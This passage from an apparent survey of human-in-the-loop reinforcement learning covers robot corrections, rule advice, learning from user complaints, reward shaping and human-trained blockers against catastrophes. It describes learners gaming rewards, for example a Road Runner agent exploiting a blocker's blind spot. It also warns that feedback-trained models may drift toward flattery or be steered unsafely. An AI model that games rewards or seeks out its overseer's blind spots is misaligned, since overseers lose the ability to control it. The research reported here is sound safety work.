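| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fitting a dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
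| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

The robot became faster than the policies that copied its teacher because discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one. Copying doesn't reward speed in this way. Even after a hundred successes in a row, the robot's true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, which would matter on an assembly line.

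The training times include computation, resets and pauses. The operator gave fewer and shorter corrections as the robot improved, and eventually none. But the operator had to keep watching, so the training times are also a fair estimate of the operator's time.

The robot needed corrections to do the precise tasks reliably. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel. In a third task, flipping an object in a pan, it succeeded every time without corrections, which a person can hardly give in the middle of a flip. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot failed at all three tasks.

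Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task for the robot, especially early in training. Such takeovers lead the learner to overestimate the value of the states the person rescued it from. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises systems with takeovers in general for treating all steps of a successful attempt alike, including the behaviour that made a takeover necessary.

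### Espresso, laundry and boxes

HIL-SERL trains a new policy for each task. The company Physical Intelligence instead starts from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of that name and RECAP, the method that trains it. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. It then attempts a specific task while people mark each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take over.

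From these marks, a second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. Its predictions give the advantage of each action. Suppose the network predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The robot has saved 20 steps, so the advantage is +20. If the network predicts 280 instead, the robot has lost 30 steps and the advantage is −30.

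The program then adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the figure exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. It usually sets the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own practice counts as positive. The model learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When it works on its own, its input always includes "Advantage: positive".

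RECAP labels every human correction as positive, whatever the second network predicts, because it assumes the operator is an expert. Amin and colleagues admit that even experts correct unevenly, because taking over disrupts the movement, and that corrections can't improve subtle aspects of behavior such as speed. They use corrections to remove large mistakes and rely on practice to improve the rest.

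The finished model made double espressos, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes in a factory. It succeeded in about 90% or more of attempts at every task except the hardest laundry test, folding button-up shirts. For espresso and these shirts, practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a model that had learned the task only from demonstrations. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

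Amin and colleagues count human effort in attempts rather than hours. Training on espresso making used 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections. If each corrected attempt had lasted the 200 seconds allowed in the test, those attempts alone would have taken about 24 hours. Each of two rounds of training on box assembly used 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. People also had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

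No experiment removed only the corrections, so how much they contributed is unclear. The robot received no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, and its successes per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds. In another test, it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. According to the main text, this came from practice without corrections, but an appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same experiment.

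### Fewer takeovers, and worse ones

Much of the work in 2026 aims to reduce how much the operator has to do. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a program to detect when a robot's exploration is not making progress and to steer the robot back to a more promising state. This reduced human interventions by 57% and raised the average success rate by 8.6% compared with earlier systems. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also adapts when to step in and when to hand back control as the robot improves. It still uses task rewards, and a person can still override the robot for safety.

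*BEE* (2026) leaves a vision-language-action model unchanged and trains a small policy to adjust the movements that model proposes. It uses human takeovers to train a separate model of how a person would correct a given proposal, rather than as examples to copy. This correction model then guides the small policy. In three real tasks and one simulated one, *BEE* had the highest success rate of the methods compared, and in the real tasks it needed the fewest interventions.

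RECAP's assumption that corrections are good is less plausible for humanoid robots, because the operator has to control a whole body and two hands with fingers. *ROVE* (2026) reports that people who take over such a robot just before it fails often hesitate, move inefficiently or make mistakes. ROVE therefore trains a value function on both good and bad behaviour and uses it to decide what the robot should learn from each takeover. On real tasks requiring fine control, this outperformed other methods of learning from experience, and the robot kept improving over several rounds of practice and correction.

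## Advice and criticism in words

A takeover shows the learner what to do in one stretch of a task, while the rule "never turn back" applies to every cell of the corridor, including cells the learner hasn't reached. But a Q-learner stores only numbers, so using the rule requires translating it into changes to those numbers.

### Compiling a rule into a network

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let an observer give a learner instructions at any point in training. The learner estimated its Q-values with a neural network, and a program converted the instructions, written in a simple programming language, into new units in that network. They had published a first version as *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994). Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on the first version,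 gives an example from a video game in which the learner collects rewards and avoids enemies. If an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north, the learner should move east and then north. The rule enters the network in four steps:

1. A compiler translates the terms. The network's inputs show how much of each sector around the learner each kind of object fills, so "an enemy is near to the west" becomes a test on those inputs.
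2. The program adds a unit that switches on when both conditions hold, and connects it to the output for moving east.
3. It adds a second unit for the rest of the plan. This one switches on if the plan began a step earlier and the learner moved east, and it connects to the output for moving north.
4. The learner goes back to practising, and Q-learning adjusts the new connections along with the old ones.

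The conversion builds on a technique from *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* that maps logical rules into a network and then refines the network with examples.

Suppose the first unit's input starts at −6, each condition that holds adds 4, and a standard function converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If both conditions hold, the total is 2 and the unit's output is 0.88. If only one holds, the total is −2 and the output is 0.12. If the connection to the east output has a weight of 0.5, the rule adds 0.44 to the Q-value of moving east in the first case and 0.06 in the second.

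If moving east turns out worse than the network predicted, training lowers that weight and the advice has less effect. The learner can also keep the advice and add an exception. If the advice fails only when a second enemy stands to the east, training can give that input a negative connection to the unit, so the teacher doesn't have to foresee the exception.

In the 1994 experiments, learners practised for 1,000 episodes, received one of four sets of advice, then practised for 2,000 more. The comparison learners practised for 3,000 episodes without advice.

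| Advice | Average total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four gains in total reward were statistically significant. The advice on eliminating enemies had the largest effect on captures, and the advice on being surrounded had the largest effect on survival, so the content of the advice evidently mattered, not just the units it added to the network. Gustafson (2000), in *Paper Review #5*, a student's review, objected that these added units give the learner more to train, so advice might not reduce the practice needed.

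Maclin and Shavlik's learners ended up with about the same reward whether they received the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. A teacher can therefore wait to see what the learner gets wrong before writing anything. In the 1996 experiments, further advice could also bring further gains, and the method did better than a naive technique for using advice. The timing tests used prepared advice given at set points in training, so they don't show how well an ordinary observer would spot a flaw and write a rule for it.

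### From English to a formal rule

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, set out to let people advise a learner in English, because few want to do so in a programming language. Their learners played keepaway, a part of simulated robot soccer in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers on a 20 by 20 metre field. A keeper with the ball can hold it or pass to a team-mate, and the keepers earn a constant reward for every time step they keep possession.

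Kuhlmann and colleagues built a program that translates English piece by piece into CLang, an existing formal language for coaching soccer programs. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it first replaces "player 2 has the ball" with a condition and "pass to player 10" with an action. It then combines "player 2 should" and the action into a directive, and joins the condition and directive into a rule.

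The program learned its patterns from 500 CLang statements with English translations. It produced a completely correct rule for about a third of new sentences and a mostly correct one for most of the others. A mostly correct rule can still do harm. If the program dropped the "no" from "No one pass to the goalie", the keepers would receive the opposite advice.

Once a rule is in CLang, using it is simple. Whenever its condition holds, a separate *advice unit* adds 2 to the value of the action it recommends, or subtracts 2 from the value of an action it warns against. These numbers never change, but the learner can cancel them by adjusting its own estimates. Suppose holding the ball is worth 10, passing is worth 11, the learner's estimates are accurate and the advice is to hold. The total for holding is 12, so the learner holds, gets less than it expected and lowers its own estimate. Once that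 estimate drops below 9, passing looks better again. (Knox and Stone later tested a similar arrangement under the name Q augmentation.)

Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote four rules themselves after watching the keepers play, and ran five trials with each:

- Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres. This consistently lengthened possession.
- Pass to a team-mate in another quarter of the field if no opponent is there. This also helped.
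- Pass if no opponent is in the lane between the two players. The gain was smaller.
- Don't pass along the edge of the field. There was no consistent benefit.

The useful rules improved the keepers' final performance but, to the researchers' surprise, didn't help them learn faster. Combining rules usually worked less well than using one alone, though still better than using none. This may be because rules can cancel each other out. For example, if no opponent is within 8 metres and a passing lane is open, holding and passing both gain 2, so the advice favours neither.

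These tests used rules already written in CLang, so translation errors could not affect the results. The keepers could also see in all directions, which they normally can't, so that the program always determined correctly whether a rule's conditions were met.

### Learning from a complaint

A language model can use written criticism directly, without a separate system to translate it. If a user complains about an answer, the model can usually write a better one, but the improvement lasts only as long as the complaint stays in the conversation. To make the improvement last longer, training has to change the model so that it gives the better answer without the complaint.

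Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, do this by having the model rewrite its answers:

1. A classifier picks out messages in which a user asks again and gives feedback, such as a request for more detail.
2. The model rewrites its previous answer in the light of that message.
3. A program discards the rewrite if a reward model, which takes account of the user's known preferences, scores it below the original. A further filter removes poor examples.
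4. The remaining pairs become preference comparisons in which the rewrite y⁺ beats the original y⁻.

The model then learns to reduce

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from before training. The loss starts at 0.69, when the two are identical, and falls as the rewrite becomes more likely relative to the original. Both probabilities depend on the conversation so far and a short written summary of the user's preferences.

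In data from WildChat, a collection of more than a million real conversations with ChatGPT, about 26.5% of users' messages repeated a request with feedback, and only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. By contrast, people who train a learner with buttons mostly praise it. WildChat's users weren't trying to teach the model, and a satisfied user has little reason to write back.

Jin and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama generate new answers. As a result, a user may complain about something that isn't in Llama's answer. The trained model still outperformed the baselines at personalization and following instructions, and a study with human judges gave similar results. One of those baselines regenerated answers without seeing the feedback, so the trained model's advantage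 over it indicates that the users' words helped.

Their highest reported score, a 77.9% win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, came from a second method that doesn't use complaints. This method generates 64 answers to a request, and the reward model chooses the best and worst for a particular user.

For mathematics, a program simulated the users by commenting on 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had already marked the faulty steps. Its comments, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", did not give the right answer. Training on the solutions rewritten in response to these comments raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

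### A model that teaches itself

A comparison between two whole answers doesn't identify which words were at fault. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get this information from the model itself. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action, and the text before it is the state. The algorithm has five steps:

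1. The model answers a message.
2. The user replies.
3. A program inserts the reply into the original prompt, with an instruction to use this future message as a guide.
4. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates the probability of each token in the old one, and the program compares the result with the original probability.
5. Training makes tokens that became more likely in step 4 more likely in future, and the others less likely, with the user's reply no longer in the prompt.

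The comparison in step 4 gives each token yᵢ an advantage:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Here x is the conversation up to the answer and o is the user's reply.

For example, a user asks for a YES or NO on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that the answer should have been only YES or NO. Suppose that adding this objection to the prompt lowers the model's probability for the comma after "YES" from 60% to 5%, and raises its probability for "YES" from 70% to 80%. The comma's advantage is then log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, and the advantage of "YES" is log(0.8/0.7), or about +0.13. Training therefore keeps the "YES" and discourages the explanation, whereas a score of −1 for the whole answer would have counted against both.

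The update has the same form as COACH's, but uses a separate number for each token in place of the human teacher's key press. On average, it is also equivalent to *self-distillation*. In distillation, one model learns to match another's probabilities. Here both are the same model, but the teacher has the user's reply in its prompt and the learner does not.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 real conversations from a part of WildChat that other researchers had selected for signs of feedback. They also tried a random sample of the same size. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, an open model.

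| Benchmark | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Mathematics and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, but the method required no ratings, no reward model and no rewriting. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (from 37.9 to 46.1) and lost 1.2 points in mathematics and coding. The method relies on the model to interpret complaints correctly, and a small model may do this less reliably.

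The improvement did not come from imitating the answers in these conversations, which older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, had written. When Qwen3-4B learned only to copy those answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9. A comparison with another way of learning from the same replies, such as rewriting, would have been a harder test.

The method also works well when the user's reply is unrelated to the answer. If a user asks for an email and then for 27 × 4, the advantages are close to zero. Sometimes they are slightly positive, so a change of subject can count as weak approval.

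### Critiques and edits

Self-distillation can use any text that is relevant to an answer. *A Brief Overview* (2026) lists compiler errors, failed software tests and human critique as possible sources. In much of the work on critiques so far, the critic is a program.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared kinds of feedback from a frozen critic model. A critique that followed the learner's reasoning step by step worked best, beating GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, by 16.11 points and self-distillation from a correct reference solution by 5.27. A reference solution differs from the learner's in wording and approach throughout, so it creates pressure to change even the correct steps. The critique changed the probabilities mainly where the reasoning had failed.

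When a model is its own teacher, training the learner can also change the teacher. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this with feedback from GPT-5 mini and from the learner itself. On a chemistry task, a frozen teacher did best with both kinds of feedback. When the teacher was updated most quickly to match the learner, accuracy fell below its level before training.

People who use a model to draft emails or code often correct the draft instead of describing what is wrong with it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) sets out how a model can learn from these edits. Each example contains the context, the model's draft and the user's edited version. The edited version can serve as a demonstration to copy or as the preferred response in a comparison with the draft. The amount of editing can serve as a penalty, which is zero if the user changes nothing.

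Users edit because they need the text themselves, so they have a reason to get it right that a paid annotator lacks. But edits come without explanations, so if a user deletes a joke from an email to a client, the edit doesn't show whether the user dislikes all jokes or only those in emails to clients. The advice "No jokes with clients" would settle it. An unedited draft is as ambiguous as any other lack of feedback, because the user may have been in a hurry.

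### Users who disagree

Jin and colleagues had a model infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. About 50% preferred full answers and 36% concise ones, while 60% wanted expert-level answers and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. If a model learns from everyone's complaints without knowing who made them, some users will tell it to shorten its answers and others will tell it to expand them.

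Cobot dealt with the same problem in 2000 by learning separate values for each user. The summaries that Jin and colleagues put in the prompt serve a similar purpose. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) keeps a set of hypotheses about each user and shows them to both teacher and learner, but only the teacher sees the user's next message. The learner can then associate shorter answers with users who like them, instead of shortening its answers for everybody.

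Personalization can be fast when the user is consistent. In one test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a language model played a user who wanted concise, casual answers suitable for beginners, and it also judged the answers. It preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences flipped after 250 exchanges, the trained model soon adapted. Real users are less consistent, however, and many would quit before 50 exchanges.

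Following the user this closely is a problem when the user is wrong. If someone insists that a correct answer is mistaken, the prompt in step 3 instructs the model to be guided by the objection. If the model gives in, the correct tokens get negative advantages, and the model becomes less likely to give the right answer to the next person who asks. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that replies may reward evasive or misleading answers, and that users could deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt. Jin and colleagues' filter may catch some bad rewrites, but its reward model takes the user's preferences into account, so a flattering rewrite could pass.

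Maclin and Shavlik's learner could use the game's rewards to unlearn bad advice. A model that learns only from users' replies has no such check, so it keeps a false correction until other users object.

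## Teaching methods that work with any learner

Most teaching methods are built for one kind of learner. Maclin and Shavlik's rules become units in a neural network, and COACH adjusts the parameters of a policy. People working on hard problems often switch learning algorithms, and they may then have to rebuild the teaching method too. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked how much a person can teach without knowing anything about how the learner works.

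### A program between learner and environment

An ordinary learner receives a state and a reward and returns an action. Abel and colleagues put a *protocol program* in its place, which also receives a state and a reward and returns an action. Inside, the program can call the real learner, consult a person, or both. It can change anything that passes between learner and environment, but the learner itself is a black box. Three of these programs are:

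- *Action pruning*: the learner proposes an action, and the program checks whether the person has forbidden it in this state. If so, the program sends the learner the same state again with a penalty and waits for another proposal.
- *Reward manipulation*: the program passes on the state unchanged but replaces the environment's reward with a number from the person, who may start from the original reward or ignore it.
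- *Training in simulation*: the program sends the learner states and rewards from a simulator until the person decides that the learner is ready, and then connects it to the real environment.

A program can also change the states. For example, a person could supply useful features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and stop once the learner can work them out for itself. Abel and colleagues suggested this but didn't test it.

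One example of pruning uses a small grid in which reaching the goal earns 1, falling into lava earns −200 and every other move earns nothing. The learner first moves down from cell 34 to cell 33, which the program allows because it is safe. When the learner then proposes moving right, into the lava, the program doesn't send the move to the environment. Instead, it returns cell 33 as the learner's current position, with a reward of −200. If the learner uses Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 and estimates that start at zero, its estimate for moving right from cell 33 drops to −100, and it tries another move.

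The learner gets no sign that a person was involved. Moving right from cell 33 seems to it like hitting a wall and receiving a large penalty. The program also stores the forbidden move and blocks it automatically next time. In a small grid, the person can stop watching after the learner has tried every dangerous move once.

The penalty r, which is the reward for a blocked move, must be low enough that the learner can't gain by proposing forbidden moves. Repeating a blocked move forever is worth r / (1 − γ), and this must be less than the value of the state. In cell 2 of the corridor, which is worth 0.9, any r below 0.09 will do, even zero. But if every move earned a reward of −1 instead, the walk from cell 0 would be worth −3.44, and a learner that received zero for blocked moves would do best to propose them forever. Pruning also requires the learner to switch to another action after one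 is blocked. A learner that has finished training and always chooses the same action will keep proposing it.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Reward manipulation is riskier, because an extra reward can change which policy is best, as the engineer's bonus for entering cell 2 did. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

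In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper, goes through the proof. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. For each move from s to s′, the learner receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose cell 2 has a potential of 0.2 and the other cells have zero. Entering cell 2 now adds 0.18 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 0.2. From cell 2, going on to the goal is worth 0.7, while stepping out and back in forever, which was the better choice under the engineer's original bonus, is worth −0.2.

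To see why this always works, start with the equation that the Q-values of the best policy satisfy (averaged over the possible next states, if there are several):

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)]

If Q′(s, a) stands for Q(s, a) − Φ(s), this becomes

Q′(s, a) = (r + F) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)

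This is the original equation with r + F as the reward, so Q′ gives the Q-values for the changed task. The extra reward lowers the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The state that ends the episode must have a potential of zero, because the learner never leaves it and any potential added on arrival would never be subtracted.

The most helpful potential is the value of the state. In the corridor, every right move then earns a total reward of zero, including the last one, and every left move earns its advantage under the best policy, from −0.073 in cell 0 to −0.19 in cell 3. A learner whose estimates start at zero needs at most one wrong move in each cell to learn the best policy, even if it ignores future rewards. An engineer who already knew these values wouldn't need to train anything, but a rough estimate can also help. For a grid in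 which moves succeed 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential.

A protocol program can add potentials to any learner's reward. Abel and colleagues also cite Devlin and Kudenko's proof that the best policy stays the same even if the potentials change during training, as long as the program subtracts the potential each state had when the learner entered it. A person could therefore rate situations while watching and leave the subtraction to the program. This would avoid the loops people create when they praise individual moves.

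How much a learner benefits from potential-based shaping depends on how it learns. For a Q-learner, adding a potential is equivalent, under some assumptions, to choosing different starting estimates. Learners that build a model of the environment use rewards differently, so *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth et al.) redefines the technique for them.

### How wrong the teacher can be

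A person who forbids actions may forbid the best one. Abel and colleagues worked out how to prevent this when the teacher roughly knows the Q-values. If each of the teacher's estimates H(s, a) is within b of the true Q-value under the best policy, the program drops every action rated more than 2b below the teacher's highest-rated action in that state.

The best action is always kept. The teacher may rate it up to b too low and the top-rated action up to b too high, but the top-rated action isn't actually better, so its rating can be at most 2b higher.

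Every action that survives is also within 4b of the best:

Q(kept) ≥ H(kept) − b ≥ H(favourite) − 3b ≥ H(best) − 3b ≥ Q(best) − 4b

The first and last steps use the limit on the teacher's error. The second uses the pruning rule, and the third holds because the teacher rates nothing above the favourite.

In the corridor, suppose b is 0.03. In cells 1, 2 and 3, moving left is worse than moving right, by 0.154, 0.171 and 0.19 respectively. These differences are all more than 4b, or 0.12, so the program always drops the left moves. In cell 0 the difference is 0.073. If the teacher rates right at 0.71 and left at 0.67 there, the program keeps both actions.

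Abel and colleagues also state that the value of the learner's whole policy is never more than 4b below the best possible value. Their proof doesn't establish this, and cell 0 is a counterexample. A learner that always moves left there never leaves, so it earns 0 instead of 0.729. That loss is about six times the supposed limit. A single left move loses only 0.073, but the learner repeats the mistake at every step, and the total loss is 0.073 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), or about 0.73.

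For any policy, the shortfall in a state is the loss from the current action plus γ times the average shortfall in the next state. If no action loses more than 4b, the total is at most

4b + γ4b + γ²4b + … = 4b / (1 − γ)

The true limit is 40b when gamma is 0.9 and 400b when gamma is 0.99. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.12 in the corridor would require the teacher's estimates to be accurate to within 0.003 instead of 0.03. Pruning is still useful, since the best policy remains available and a learner that keeps exploring can find it. But to rule out bad performance before it does, the teacher has to be much more accurate than the paper implies.

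### Catcher and Taxi

Abel and colleagues ran two experiments, both with a program standing in for the person. The first used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, with a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. The learner was an existing implementation of Trust Region Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm, and the protocol program blocked any action that would break the limit. Over 16 trials, the learner with blocking did much better early on. The unassisted learner had almost caught up after 400,000 actions, but its total return over that period was about five times worse. Blocked moves left the paddle unexpectedly still, but this didn't seem to disrupt learning.

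In the second experiment, a taxi had to collect a passenger in a 10 by 10 grid and deliver them. The program blocked any attempt to drop the passenger in the wrong place and gave a penalty of 0.01 for trying. If the taxi could otherwise leave the passenger in any cell, this reduces the number of possible situations from about 10,000 to about 200. Pruning helped a Q-learner, but it helped R-MAX much more. R-MAX builds a model of its environment and explores by assuming that actions it hasn't tried will earn the maximum reward. With pruning, it effectively solved the task after a few episodes.

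These results show that one program can help quite different learners. But the program used an exact rule for the speed limit or the drop-off point, so the results provide little evidence about human teachers, who get tired and overlook things.

### Two overseers and three Atari games

Real people did the blocking in the next experiment, by a group that included two of Abel's co-authors. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted a learner to get through its whole training without a single catastrophe, by which they meant any action the overseer considers unacceptable even from a beginner. Penalties alone can't achieve this, since the learner has to cause a catastrophe before it can receive the penalty. Their method has three stages:

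1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the learner proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it, a safe action replaces it and the learner receives a penalty.
2. A neural network, the *blocker*, learns to imitate the person's decisions. The experimenters set it to block too much rather than too little.
3. The blocker takes over, and the learner trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

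Two of the researchers acted as overseers. Because Atari games have no real catastrophes, the team invented some. They chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseers didn't need to be good at the games.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
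| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, against 50 without oversight |

Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocking didn't appear to slow learning down.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained learners that received very large penalties for catastrophes but could still cause them. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped completely. In Pong, this was because they forgot to avoid the forbidden zone, which they seldom saw once they had mastered the game. A learner's probability of moving there varied between one in a billion and 30%. The attempts stopped when the experimenters turned off both further learning and random choice, but turning off random choice alone didn't help. A blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently if the learner keeps learning.

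The Pong blocker also worked with new learners, including one that used a different algorithm and one that the team had trained to enter the forbidden zone. It stopped every attempt to enter the zone. This is the best evidence for the black-box approach, because the person didn't have to repeat hours of work for each new learner.

Road Runner was harder because a learner can score more by losing a life at the right moment. It then replays part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. The first blocker worked well for a long time, but after 16 million frames the learner discovered that it could run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker had apparently not learned to recognise this position as dangerous, and deaths rose almost to the level seen without oversight.

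The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training frames. Retraining the blocker cut the average death rate to a twentieth of its previous value, which gives the figure in the table. One death in 10,000 frames is still about a thousand deaths in ten million. A learner that tries millions of variations and keeps whichever score well is also, in effect, searching for the blocker's errors.

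### Why good learners take longer to oversee

Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes to learn a very simple rule. The overseer took 0.8 seconds per frame and the learner attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 frames, so collecting the examples took nearly four and a half hours. Once the learner had been trained to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples from it would take 110 days without a break. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers expected oversight to take at least a year, because learners at the time needed about 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges.

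A cautious learner creates the same problem within a single game. In Space Invaders, the learner responded to its first penalties by staying at the left edge, where it could never shoot the other barriers. Labelling enough examples would have taken about 70 hours, so the team started some games with the player in the middle or on the right.

One solution is to use a learner that needs less experience. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, had a person oversee only the first 1,000 steps. Their learner began by planning with a model of the environment and later switched to ordinary practice. With a blocker, it caused 7 catastrophes in a 4 by 4 grid with a fire, compared with 54 for a learner that had a blocker but no model. In a slightly harder task with water to avoid, the figures were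 22 and 157. Part of this reduction came from the model alone, since adding it without a blocker cut catastrophes in the second task from 188 to 100. Both tasks were tiny, and neither learner avoided catastrophes entirely.

A model can also help with dangers that must be avoided several steps ahead. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated a puck that needs about 13 steps to brake from full speed, so a blocker that checks only the next step reacts too late. Their blocker uses a learned model to predict the next several steps, and if it predicts a collision, a planner chooses a safer action now. This almost eliminated collisions in the puck tasks.

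The overseer only had to label the obstacle as dangerous, without judging how early to brake. This took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. To get enough examples, the team hid the collision penalties from the learner during this stage and sometimes started it close to the obstacle. Someone still has to decide how far ahead the program should look, which requires some knowledge of the task.

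More recent systems also try to automate the decision of when to step in. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a function to predict when a person would step in, and the learner asks for help less often as its actions come to match the person's. *UniIntervene* decides when to step in by adding up the robot's recent shortfalls from an expected rate of progress. It aims to bring the robot to a good state that followed a similar past failure.

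The average success rate rose from 81% with HIL-SERL alone to 88% with *UniIntervene*, but this gain could be due to chance, because the team ran only 20 test attempts per task. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, go further and aim to provide corrections without human help. They argue that relying on people to watch constantly limits how long training can last, because they get tired, react late and cost a lot.

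### What a black box hides

A teacher who cannot look inside the learner can discourage a forbidden action only by penalizing it, and a penalty in one state can also discourage the action in states where it is correct. In Taxi, dropping the passenger is wrong in 99 cells and right in one. If the learner stores a separate number for each state and action, penalties in the wrong cells don't affect the right one. But a neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so each penalty may also make it less likely to drop the passenger at the destination, even before the learner has ever been there.

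Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) analysed this effect in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They proved that if the network represents the states similarly enough, the probability of the needed action is at most e^(−K) / n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with training. With six actions and K at 5, that upper limit is about one in 900. Actions that are rarely possible but essential, such as opening a door or going down a staircase, are most at risk.

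The usual remedy is *masking*, which sets the probability of impossible actions to zero inside the learner and needs no penalty. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020), learners on a 10 by 10 map took 3.43% of their training to find the first reward with a penalty of 0.01 for impossible actions, and about 0.06% with masking. But masking requires access to the learner's action probabilities, which a protocol program doesn't have.

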